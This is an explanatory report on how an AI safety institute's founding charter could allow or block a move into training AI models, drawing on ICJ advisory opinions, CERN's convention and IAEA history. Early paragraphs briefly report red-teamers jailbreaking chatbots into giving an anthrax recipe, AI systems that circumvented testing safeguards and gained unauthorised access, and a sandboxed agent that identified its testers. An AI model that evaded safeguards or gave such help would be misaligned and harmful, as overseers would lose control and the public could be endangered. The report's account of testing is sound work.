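# How the charter of an AI safety institute permits or prevents a later move into AI development

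## AI safety institutes and what it would mean for one to develop AI

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Several of these bodies run joint tests through an international network. Private companies generally build the models, and the institutes examine them. Whether an institute could later build models itself depends largely on the terms on which its government founded it.

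In an ordinary project, the British institute (AISI) gets access to a model, tests it, and reports its findings. Access is the weakest of these steps. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but no law requires a company to hand anything over. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted.

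The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the testing. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's red team (staff who act as attackers) also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

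The results go to the company, which tries to fix the fault and tells the institute what it did. Some results also become public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, which it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of such tests. By the end of a project, the institute has learned a good deal about the model but does not own any part of the model.

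A body's charter is its founding instrument, which can be a treaty, statute, regulation, ministerial decision or memorandum. These differ greatly in legal weight. AISI is a directorate, a division of a government ministry. Its partnership with the Australian institute rests on a memorandum that two ministers signed in Canberra in May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A weightier instrument is the agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

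Five features of a charter, or of the arrangements around it, bear on a later move into building AI:

- the mandate clause, which sets out the body's purposes and functions
- the rules for changing the charter
- the kind of legal entity the body is
- who owns its compute, meaning the processing capacity used to train and run models
- who can get the security clearance to work there

Even a small change in an institute's function can require a wider mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help British testing firms become trusted providers, and they accept that this would need a conscious political decision to widen its remit. Training models would be a much larger change.

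### Five levels of activity

Development means training AI models for use, as distinct from testing models that others have made. Much of what a research institute might want to do falls somewhere between the two, because it involves training a model that nobody outside the laboratory will ever use. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Testing other developers' models.
2. Research on existing models, including modifying open ones.
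3. Training small models for experiments.
4. Training a near-frontier model for safety research.
5. Training frontier models for use.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

Level 1, the anthrax exercise, needs skilled people more than machines, since the developer can run the model on its own computers while the institute sends the prompts. The sums are modest. The Indian Express reports £360 million of government money for AISI and about $10 million this year for its American counterpart. The testers have to keep the company's secrets and also some of their own methods secret, because a reliable way to extract a weapon recipe is itself dangerous. Liability for damage is already an issue at this level. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal by 22 political leaders, mentions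 AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A public body that ran a test with that outcome would have to account for it.

AISI already works at level 2 as well. It describes its research as covering both the capabilities of advanced models and the development of measures against their risks. In April 2026 it reported an experiment in which its engineers ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Where a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, researchers can go further and retrain it, for instance to see how easily its safety training can be removed. The institute needs its own compute for this, because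 no company is running the model for it. It also takes on a new liability, because a model it has stripped of safeguards is its own product, which it has to keep from leaking.

At level 3 the institute trains a model from scratch, so it controls everything the model learns. A team might train two small models that differ only in that one has no virology in its training data, and then measure how much help each gives with a pathogen. The institute needs engineers who can manage a training run, as well as a budget for chips, and it becomes answerable for its training data, including copyrighted text. It needs little more secrecy than before, because a small model can usually do less than models that anyone can download.

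The big jump in cost comes at level 4. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory whose core mission would be the scientific problem of trustworthy AI, with €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive compute. That is roughly seventy times the sum behind AISI. A laboratory on this scale would also hold model weights that rival companies and foreign intelligence services would like to steal, since anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. The center's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* therefore recommends tiers of access, ranging from open research and industrial partnerships to top-level security. Liability grows with the harm a thief could do with the model, or the harm the model could do if the laboratory lost control of it.

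At Level 5, the developer also offers its model to users. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes this for a group of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, which would build frontier models together and offer them to industries that need reliable tools. Besides the compute for training, the developer needs compute to run the model for as long as people use it. It also has obligations to its customers and to anyone its product harms, and commercial secrets to protect. A safety institute that took on this role would compete with the companies whose models it tests.

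Strictly, only level 5 is development, but level 4 differs from it mainly in intention. An institute that had trained a near-frontier model would already have the staff, chips and weights. To reach level 5, it would only have to decide to release the model and find the money to run it.

### Why levels 3 and 4 run into each other

Someone drafting a charter to allow small experiments but forbid large training runs would probably set a numerical limit on the size of a run, which is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A fixed limit goes out of date quickly. As the largest runs grow, a run that once counted as large becomes routine, and the limit blocks experiments that no one meant to forbid. A relative limit, say one per cent of the largest known run, keeps pace with the field, but it lets the institute train bigger models every year without anyone having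 decided that it should. It also depends on companies disclosing the size of their runs.

A limit on training compute also does not prevent an institute from retraining somebody else's model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that downloads and modifies such a model has something close to a frontier model, at least for hacking, while formally doing level 2 work.

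Safety research also creates pressure to work with larger models. A safeguard that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers always have a respectable reason to repeat an experiment at a larger size. AISI's directors came close to this point in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems, as quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). One could equally read that as a case for slowing down or for giving safety researchers a more capable system to work on.

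Limiting an institute to "safety" does not clearly rule out AI development. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, divides the field into creating trustworthy systems, evaluating risks, and monitoring systems after release. It calls the first of these "Development". The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* likewise describes a mission to build AI systems that people can trust. An unqualified mandate for "AI safety research" could plausibly cover training a very large model, so long as the aim was to make it safe.

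An organisation can also develop a model for use without building a large general-purpose one. In October 2026, CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. According to *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026), the model is meant to replace some of the specialised algorithms that physicists now use to identify particles. The partners gave no budget or timetable. Building the model would count as development because it is intended for use, although it would not be a general-purpose frontier model. A clause that limits only the size of models would allow this kind of work, while a clause against training "for use" would prevent it.

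### Proposals for a joint institution

Some people wanted governments to do more than test AI even before the first AI safety institute existed. In May 2022, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a Stanford University white paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, set out a plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, following a recommendation that a US national commission on AI had made the year before. The institute would have a laboratory at an established American university and would do basic and applied research and development as well as work on governance. The United States and allied governments would fund it jointly and negotiate a founding agreement covering its governance, values, research security and agenda. The US National Science Foundation would be the main sponsor at first, under a cooperative agreement. Once the institute was mature, the US government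 could consider turning it into a federally funded research and development center, a type of laboratory that an outside organisation runs for the government.

This covers levels 2 and 3. The white paper puts anything on the scale of CERN outside its scope, which in practice excludes levels 4 and 5. But "applied R&D" sets no upper limit on model size, so if the founding agreement used only those words, the budget would be the main limit.

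By 2025 the usual name for something more ambitious was a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to share equipment none of them could afford alone. The name is not very informative, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found overlapping and competing accounts of what such a body would do, which it sorted into five concepts. It proposes comparing them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that looks at existing rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. The tool suits a body that would have to buy scarce chips and compete with AI companies for staff, and it shifts the argument from what a CERN for AI should be called to whether anyone needs what it would produce.

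Proposals with this name, and similar ones, range from level 2 to level 5. An essay from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes a version that would study safety and leave building AI systems to others. It would still need its own data centres, and it would probably not control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for access to them, much as AISI does. The essay lists Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, among the supporters of some kind of international research institution. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, envisions developing AI jointly. He compares AI development today to a world in which one person puts up each building, because builders are not allowed to team up or do not trust each other's countries, and argues that a group would make better and safer buildings.

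Proposals for the middle powers go straight to level 5. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US has about 75 per cent of global AI compute, China 15 and the EU 5, and claims that pooled resources would be enough to build competitive frontier models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* also proposes that middle powers share the costs, partly by betting on alternatives to the current way of building AI.

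Some proposals for an international AI developer would set it up separately instead of growing it out of a safety body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models, and a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would spread access to the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly places oversight and an American-led development partnership in different institutions, and predicts that they will take shape gradually over years or decades.

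Governments' own proposals are far more cautious. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched the call mentioned above. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Norwegian prime minister compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, founds no agency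 and sets no thresholds. The call covers level 1 of the five levels, plus regulatory functions outside the scale, and does not propose joint development. The international organisation OpenAI has requested, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, is also meant for oversight, including the power to slow development down.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish proposed international standards, and that the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals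 and councils. Britain's offer fits levels 1 and 2 and does not include joint development. Day to day, such cooperation may resemble the renewed British-Canadian partnership described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), which involves exchanges on evaluation methods, possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

On 2 December, two days after Burnham spoke, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched a joint laboratory in Paris that would go further than testing. The laboratory, called the European Future AI Initiative, has the support of the European Commission. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners are to supply €800 million over five years as money, computing time and engineering help. The states are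 considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. They would pool it in a public consortium, which would be the shareholder of a non-profit company that hires the researchers and picks the projects.

This is not a safety institute. Its research topics are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, which suggests at least level 3. It may reach level 4, depending partly on whether the states can combine enough of those processors for a single experiment. The founders want open science and expect to create companies from some of the results, so development in the strict sense is a real possibility. However, they have not yet settled the licences for the models or their weights.

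## What a mandate clause permits and how it is interpreted

A mandate clause cannot list everything the body will ever want to do, so lawyers eventually have to decide whether the body may do something the clause does not mention. International law governs that decision if states founded the body by treaty, while a domestic institute such as AISI gets its powers from national law.

Lawyers begin with the general rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). They give the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider later practice if it shows that the parties agree on what the words mean. The International Court of Justice explained in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that a charter differs from other treaties because it creates a new body with a certain autonomy,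 so its interpretation can also depend on what that body needs to work effectively and on the body's own practice.

The principle of implied powers gives a body the powers that its charter does not state but that it needs to perform its stated functions. It is in tension with the principle of speciality, which limits an international organisation to the powers its members gave it for its purposes. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, developed both principles in a series of advisory opinions, which are answers to legal questions from UN bodies. These opinions carry great weight, although they do not normally bind anyone.

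### How the Court has dealt with unstated powers

The leading case on implied powers is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In December 1948, after several UN agents were harmed on duty, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring an international claim against the state responsible. The UN Charter does not mention such a power. The Assembly asked separately about damage to the UN itself, such as the cost of replacing an agent on a distant mission, and damage to the victim or the victim's heirs.

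The judges first had to decide whether the UN could hold rights against states. They inferred that it could, because the members had given it organs and special tasks, and had promised to assist it. They also pointed out that the UN could hardly function if it needed 58 or more foreign ministries to act together every time it had a claim. They agreed unanimously that the UN could bring a claim for damage to itself.

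The claim for the victim's own losses was harder to justify, because a state normally brings that kind of claim for its nationals. The Court held that the UN has unstated powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". It reasoned that the UN has to send agents into dangerous places, and that an agent's own government may have no legal ground for a claim or may be unwilling to make one. An agent who relied on that government for protection might also lose his independence from it, which the Charter requires him to keep. The Court concluded that the UN has to protect its agents itself, and must therefore be able to bring claims on their behalf. The judges accepted this by eleven votes to four.

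The power they found was modest. A claim over an injured envoy helps the UN carry out missions it already had the authority to send. By the same reasoning, a treaty body whose function is to test AI models could buy computers, hire engineers and sign secrecy agreements with developers, even if its charter mentioned none of these. To train a model, it would have to show that it could not test properly without one of its own.

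Thirteen years later, the International Court of Justice applied a looser test in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). The General Assembly had sent a force to the Middle East in 1956 to supervise a ceasefire, and the Security Council had sent another to the Congo in 1960. Under the Charter, members bear "the expenses of the Organization" in shares that the Assembly sets, and they disagreed about whether these expenses included the cost of the two forces. Objectors argued that peace and security were the Security Council's responsibility, and that under the Charter the Council was supposed to settle the cost of any force in special agreements with the states that supplied it.

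By nine votes to five, the International Court of Justice held that the costs of the UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo were expenses of the UN. The Court asked whether the spending served one of the UN's purposes, and readily found that it did, because the first of those purposes is keeping the peace. It also found that the Security Council has the primary responsibility for peace but not the only one. Only the Council can order coercive action, but the Middle East force had the consent of the states concerned.

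The opinion also contains a presumption that helps an organisation seeking to expand its work. When an organisation takes action that is appropriate for fulfilling one of its stated purposes, the Court presumes that it has acted within its powers. This test is much easier to meet than one requiring the action to be essential. Even if the wrong organ made the decision, the organisation may still owe the money, so an AI body might have to pay for chips that its council had no authority to order. The presumption gives a technical agency less room, because the Court was considering the UN, whose purposes are far broader.

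That difference mattered when the Court considered a request from the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1993 the WHO's assembly of member states asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would be breaking international law, given the effects on health and the environment. A specialised UN agency may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities, so the judges had to decide what the WHO's activities were.

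As written, the WHO's mandate looked wide enough. The last of the 22 functions in its constitution is to take all necessary action to attain the organisation's objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples. The WHO also had a medical argument, since its experts had concluded in 1987 that the only way to deal with the health effects of nuclear war was to prevent it. The assembly reasoned that prevention required clarity about the law.

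By 11 votes to 3, the International Court of Justice declined to give the WHO an opinion on whether using nuclear weapons is legal. The Court accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people from them. But it reasoned that those effects are the same whether or not the use is legal, so the WHO's work does not depend on the answer. It found that none of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution had a "sufficient connection" with the question. It also refused to find an implied power, because that would disregard the principle of speciality, which limits an international organization to the purposes its member states gave it. The Court added that states had left disarmament and the use of force to the UN itself, and that a health agency could not take over a subject merely because it affected health.

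Speciality leaves an organisation a good deal of freedom in choosing the means for its own task, but very little in choosing a new task. The Court quoted an earlier ruling by its predecessor that the commission that managed the Danube had only the functions states had given it, but could exercise them to their full extent unless its statute restricted it. Most disputes will be about whether a proposal is a means to the existing task or a new task.

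If a treaty body for AI safety wanted to train a near-frontier model for research, its lawyers could build on the 1949 opinion. They might argue that a tester that needs a company's permission is not independent of the company, just as a UN agent who needs his government's protection is not independent of his government. They could point to AISI's 17 days without access to new American models. Opponents could build on the 1996 opinion and argue that a model's dangers are the same whoever trained it, so the body can study them without becoming a developer. Their case would be stronger if the same states had set up a separate joint developer, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed in 2023, because the Court considered how states had divided the work among UN bodies.

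The opponents' argument seems stronger as long as a smaller power would be enough. A body that lacks access to a company's model has a reason to demand access or pay for it, but training its own model would not show it what was in the company's. The case for training is stronger when the research is about how training produces dangerous behaviour, since a finished model may not show that. Neither argument does much to justify releasing the body's model to the public.

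### What later practice adds

When a mandate clause is unclear, the members' conduct can settle what it means. The International Court of Justice wrote in its 1949 opinion that the UN's rights depend partly on functions "developed in practice", and in 1962 it relied heavily on the UN's budgets. The General Assembly had set money aside every year since 1947 for unforeseen peace and security expenses, usually without a dissenting vote. It had also treated the Middle East force as a UN expense year after year, although the members argued about how to share the cost.

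The Congo operation shows how quickly members can settle a doubt about an official's authority. The Secretary-General had himself chosen which states to ask for troops, and objectors said only the Security Council could do so. He reported his choices to the Council on 18 July 1960, four days after it authorised the operation. On 22 July the Council unanimously commended him, and in August it confirmed his authority. The Court regarded these actions as an emphatic ratification.

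In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that the WHO's practice counted against it, because its earlier reports and resolutions on nuclear weapons dealt with their effects on health and never with whether their use was legal. The WHO also could not rely on the resolution that put the question to the Court. The assembly had adopted it over opposition the first time the subject came up, so it did not show that the members agreed. The Court added that a majority vote can follow every rule of procedure and still approve something outside the organisation's powers.

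An AI body could therefore widen its mandate more easily by small steps than by a large one. Suppose its council pays for a small training run one year and a slightly larger one the next, and no member objects. After ten years, the body's lawyers could plausibly argue that all the members understand "safety research" to include training. A government that prefers the narrow reading needs to object early and have its objection recorded, even when the experiment is harmless. The practice would support only similar work, though, so ten years of experimental models that never left the laboratory would do little to show whether the body may offer one to the public.

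A mandate's effect also depends on who interprets it. The drafters of the UN Charter rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice the final say on its meaning, so each UN organ initially judges the extent of its own powers. If an AI body has a similar charter, a council that votes to train a model also decides, in effect, that the charter permits it. Outvoted members can object, but there may be no court to hear their objection.

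### Four draft clauses for an AI safety institute

Drafters can leave more or less room for this kind of argument. Here are four versions of a mandate clause for an institute that states found by treaty:

- Broad purpose: "The Institute shall promote the safety of advanced AI."
- Closed list: "The Institute shall confine its activities to (a) testing AI models made by others, (b) research on methods of testing, and (c) publishing its findings."
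- Named facility: "The Institute shall build and operate a computing centre of 2,000 AI chips for research on the safety of AI models."
- Express prohibition: "The Institute shall promote the safety of advanced AI. It shall not train any AI model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP."

The prohibition comes with a purpose attached because a ban alone gives the institute nothing to do.

Suppose the institute wants to retrain an open model to see how easily its safety training can be removed, train a mid-sized model with 10²³ FLOP for research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intended), and train and release a frontier model with 10²⁷ FLOP. The sizes are illustrative.

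| Clause | Modify an open model | Train a mid-sized model for alignment research | Train a frontier model for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Closed list | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Named facility | Yes | Yes | Not at its own centre |
| Express prohibition | Probably | Yes | No |

The broad purpose clause easily justifies both research projects, since each is an appropriate way to promote safety. The release is doubtful because running a public AI service is a different task from making AI safe. The institute could argue that the surest way to make AI safe is to give people a safe model instead of a dangerous one, and if its council agreed, the presumption from 1962 would help. But one could defend almost any product by saying that the world would be safer if a careful body made it. The IAEA's statute has a similarly broad purpose clause, though it also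 lists functions.

The closed list rules out the release, because nothing on the list requires it. It allows the institute to modify an open model, since stripping out the safety training is a way of testing how robust that training is. Whether it allows the institute to train the mid-sized model depends on the purpose the researchers give. To check whether a test can find a hidden flaw, they need a model they know has one, and training it themselves may be the most reliable way to get it. That training could be an implied power under "research on methods of testing". If they describe the same run as an attempt to build a better-behaved model, it falls outside the list.

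Drafters often end a list with a catch-all, but it may add little. The WHO's was about as broad as such a phrase can be, and the request still failed. A list can also grant a wide power explicitly. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint *Building CERN for AI* includes "scaling promising approaches into cutting-edge systems" among four areas of work. If a charter used those words, the institute would not need an implied power to train large models.

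The facility clause limits which runs the institute can complete in a practical time. If each of the 2,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the centre performs 8 × 10¹⁷. It can finish the mid-sized run in about 35 hours, but the frontier run would take about 40 years. This limit is effective until the institute replaces its chips. With the same number of chips, each ten times as fast, the frontier run would take four years. The clause also leaves open whether the institute may rent computers elsewhere. A lawyer could reasonably call that an ordinary means of doing research, so a drafter who wants the centre's capacity to be the limit should add that the institute may use only the centre's computers.

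The express prohibition is the hardest to argue around, because an implied power can only fill a gap in the charter. But the ban may strengthen the institute's case for training runs below the limit, since states that forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP appear to accept smaller ones. It is also unclear how the limit applies to open models. Suppose the original developer used 10²⁵ FLOP, and the institute retrains the model with a ten-thousandth of that. The project is well within the limit if only the institute's own computation counts, but it is prohibited if the original training counts too. The second reading would rule out a kind of research that safety institutes already do. A real charter should specify which computation counts, which this draft does not.

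### Why a fixed FLOP limit changes its meaning

A fixed limit blocks more experiments as training runs grow, but it also becomes more permissive as engineers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they halve the amount needed every year, then after ten years a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model that would have taken 2¹⁰ × 10²⁴, or about 10²⁷, FLOP when the states signed the treaty. The institute could then lawfully train a model as capable as the frontier model that the drafters meant to forbid. If each halving takes eight months, it could do so in less than seven years.

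By then, the institute's model would look small next to the newest ones. If the states wanted the limit to stop the institute from competing with companies, it would still work, because customers prefer the best model. If they were worried about a public body holding a model that can help someone make a weapon, the limit would have failed, because the model would be no less dangerous when others have better ones.

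The limit also does not cover computation outside the training run. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2025 that progress was coming to depend heavily on reinforcement learning after the main run, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers, and on techniques that use extra computation while the model is answering. A charter might count the reinforcement learning as training, but the computation used in answering comes later and would not count toward the limit. The institute could also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which would give the small model some of the large one's ability without adding the computation behind the large one to the institute's total.

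Interpretation can do little to update a numerical limit such as 10²⁴, because the number has one ordinary meaning. If the charter instead forbids training a "frontier model", a lawyer can argue that the meaning changes with the field, because the term refers to whatever is most capable at the time. A treaty's purpose helps to explain unclear words, but it is a weak justification for replacing one clear figure with another. To change the number, the members would have to amend the charter, unless it already lets the institute's council reset it.

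### CERN's convention

CERN's founders used all four kinds of clause. Their 1953 treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960), began with a broad purpose, collaboration in nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It then confined the organisation to a list of activities. The main one was to build and run a laboratory with two particle accelerators, a synchro-cyclotron of about 600 million electronvolts and a proton synchrotron of more than ten billion. (An electronvolt is the unit physicists use for a particle's energy.) The treaty also barred the organisation from any concern with "work for military requirements" and required it to make its results generally available.

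The treaty's list left one opening. CERN's council could approve a "supplementary programme" by a two-thirds majority of all the member states. Members could choose whether to join the programme, and only those that joined had to pay for it and could vote on it. The treaty did not define what such a programme could include, so the council could in principle add any project that fitted the general purpose.

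The council probably used this opening for the intersecting storage rings, a machine, connected to the synchrotron, that collides two beams of protons. The revised text, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) as amended in 1971, lists the rings separately from the basic programme. It requires a new vote before CERN can build another laboratory but not for the rings, most likely because the council had already approved them under the old clause when it recommended the new text in December 1967.

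The members revised the treaty to allow the other laboratory, which was to have a synchrotron of 300 billion electronvolts. The original treaty provided for only one laboratory, with one director. It already allowed a synchrotron of that energy, since it set a minimum and no maximum. The members could have argued that a second laboratory was just a very large supplementary programme, but they preferred to amend the text. The amendment took effect in January 1971, more than three years after the council recommended it, because every member had to accept it.

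The revised text describes kinds of facility, whereas the old one described particular machines. CERN may now run "one or more" laboratories, each with "one or more particle accelerators". The list of programmes still includes the machines of the time, but the council can also approve, by a two-thirds majority, any other programme that fits the general description. The text therefore permits the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's best-known machine today, without naming it.

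CERN's members kept the military exclusion word for word. Because it concerns the purpose of the work, it meant the same for a machine of 300 billion electronvolts as for one of ten billion. If the founders had instead capped the energy of the machines to keep CERN peaceful, the members would have had to rewrite the cap or give up the new laboratory. A weakness of banning a purpose is that people can disagree about what a piece of research is for, but such a ban does not become outdated as the equipment improves.

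CERN's statement of intent with Mistral is a new test of the convention's revised text, which does not mention AI. The model, called Flare, will apply the idea behind large language models to particle collisions, according to CNA. For a decade, CERN has used several separate AI tools to turn raw data from its experiments into pictures of the events.

The most promising words are "necessary ancillary apparatus", which the convention allows for research with the accelerators. A particle detector qualifies, and software that interprets what the detector records could too. CERN has a respectable argument that such software is necessary, because it expects ten times as many collisions after an upgrade due around 2030. Consistent with this reading, CERN's AI strategy for 2026–2030 puts AI in the same tradition as cryogenics and magnet design, which CERN developed because its physics needed them.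 If someone objected that a trained model is not "apparatus", CERN could turn to the council's power to perform other functions necessary for the convention's purposes. The situation is close to that of 1949, because CERN would be using a new means to carry out an existing task.

CERN needs a separate legal basis to work with a company. In 1953 its convention provided for collaboration with "national research institutions". The revised text says "other research institutions", which fits Mistral better, though it is still a stretch to call a business that sells AI a research institution. A safer basis is the article that lets the council approve cooperation with other organisations and institutions by a two-thirds majority. Digital Watch's *CERN unveils AI strategy to advance research and operations* lists strategic partnerships among the ways CERN hopes to expand its use of AI. This would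 help as evidence of practice only if the member states themselves had agreed to it.

Both partners also said that the models could later serve other sciences, which is harder to fit within the convention. A model for chemistry or medicine would not be apparatus for an accelerator, and it is difficult to see how it would be "essentially related" to nuclear research. Even if CERN were very good at building such a model, that would probably not give it the authority to do so, just as the WHO's expertise on the effects of nuclear weapons did not give it authority over a neighbouring subject. The members would be wise to amend the convention before CERN builds one.

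The duty to publish could also prevent Mistral from keeping an exclusive version of the trained model. If the model counts as a result of CERN's experimental or theoretical work, CERN has to make it generally available. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said that the partnership would advance AI that can "serve the whole physics community and be shared", but she did not say whether this includes the weights. If member states disagreed about what CERN must publish and the council could not settle the dispute, it would go to the International Court of Justice under CERN's convention, unless the states concerned agreed on another method.

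## How the IAEA gained functions without amending its statute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has taken on far more new work than CERN, yet its members have never changed the list of functions in its statute. According to the IAEA, the three amendments in force all concern the article on the Board of Governors, the group of member states that takes most of the Agency's decisions. Two more, on the Board and the budget cycle, were approved in 1999 but still lack the acceptances they need to take effect.

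For each new function, it helps to ask which words the Agency relied on, who decided, who had to consent separately, and who paid.

### The text of 1956

US President Eisenhower proposed the Agency in December 1953. The drafters expected it to work partly as a trading company. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) describes an early draft in which a "General Manager" would run a body that bought and resold nuclear plant and fuel. Fischer took part in the negotiations and worked for the Agency until 1981, so he is well informed but not detached. The trade also had a military purpose. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, Eisenhower wanted the Agency to draw down American and Soviet stocks of the fissile material used in bombs until neither side had enough to knock out the other in a surprise attack.

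The drafters therefore gave the Agency wide powers. Article II sets two aims: to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as the Agency can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The functions are in Article III. They are the same in the IAEA's current text as in the original, which the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958) reproduces. Among other things, the Agency may:

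- perform "any operation or service useful in research on, or development or practical application of" peaceful atomic energy
- provide materials, services, equipment and facilities for that work
- apply safeguards, meaning checks against military use, to anything it supplies, to a deal between states if they ask, or to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks
- set safety standards, and apply them to a state's activities if the state asks
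- acquire or build facilities, if those it can otherwise use are inadequate or the terms are unsatisfactory

Article IX lets members make nuclear material available to the Agency, which is responsible for storing whatever it holds. Article XI covers "Agency projects", in which a member asks for help with, for example, a reactor. Article XII lists inspectors' powers, including access "at all times" to any place the agreed safeguards cover.

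These powers do not let the Agency inspect a country just because it is a member. Fischer writes that the only legal obligation a state took on by joining was to pay its share of the costs. Article XII applies only to Agency projects and to arrangements in which the states concerned have asked for safeguards. India, which opposed extensive inspection, added a phrase limiting the Agency's rights to those relevant to the project or arrangement.

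Within those limits, the Board can do a lot without anyone else's approval. It decides by a simple majority, except on the size of the budget, which needs two-thirds. The technical assistance programme shows how easily the Agency could add work that did not intrude on anyone. Article III does not explicitly list technical assistance among the Agency's functions, but in 1959 the Agency began sending experts and equipment to developing countries and training their scientists. It soon decided that the agreements for this assistance were not "Agency projects", so the Board did not have to approve each one and the recipient did not have to accept safeguards. Voluntary contributions paid for most of the programme, which was worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s.

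### Safeguards on single plants

Safeguards were much more controversial. Under safeguards, a state keeps records of its nuclear material and reports on them, and inspectors compare the records with what is in the plant. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the Agency postpone setting up a safeguards division. The Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6.

The IAEA's first safeguards case was a Japanese research reactor, JRR-3, for which Canada had in effect donated the uranium. Both governments wanted to put the statute's safeguards articles into use. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved rules for that one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with four abstentions. Writing new rules for every reactor would have been slow, so in January 1961 the Board adopted general rules for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. By 1968 it had extended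 safeguards to reactors of any size and to plants that reprocess used fuel or make new fuel.

The later votes were easier because the Soviet Union changed sides in June 1963. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was Soviet concern about West Germany's nuclear programme. The statute's wording was the same in 1959, when the Board was divided, as in 1965, when it unanimously approved a much fuller system. Politics determined how far the Board would go within what the text allowed.

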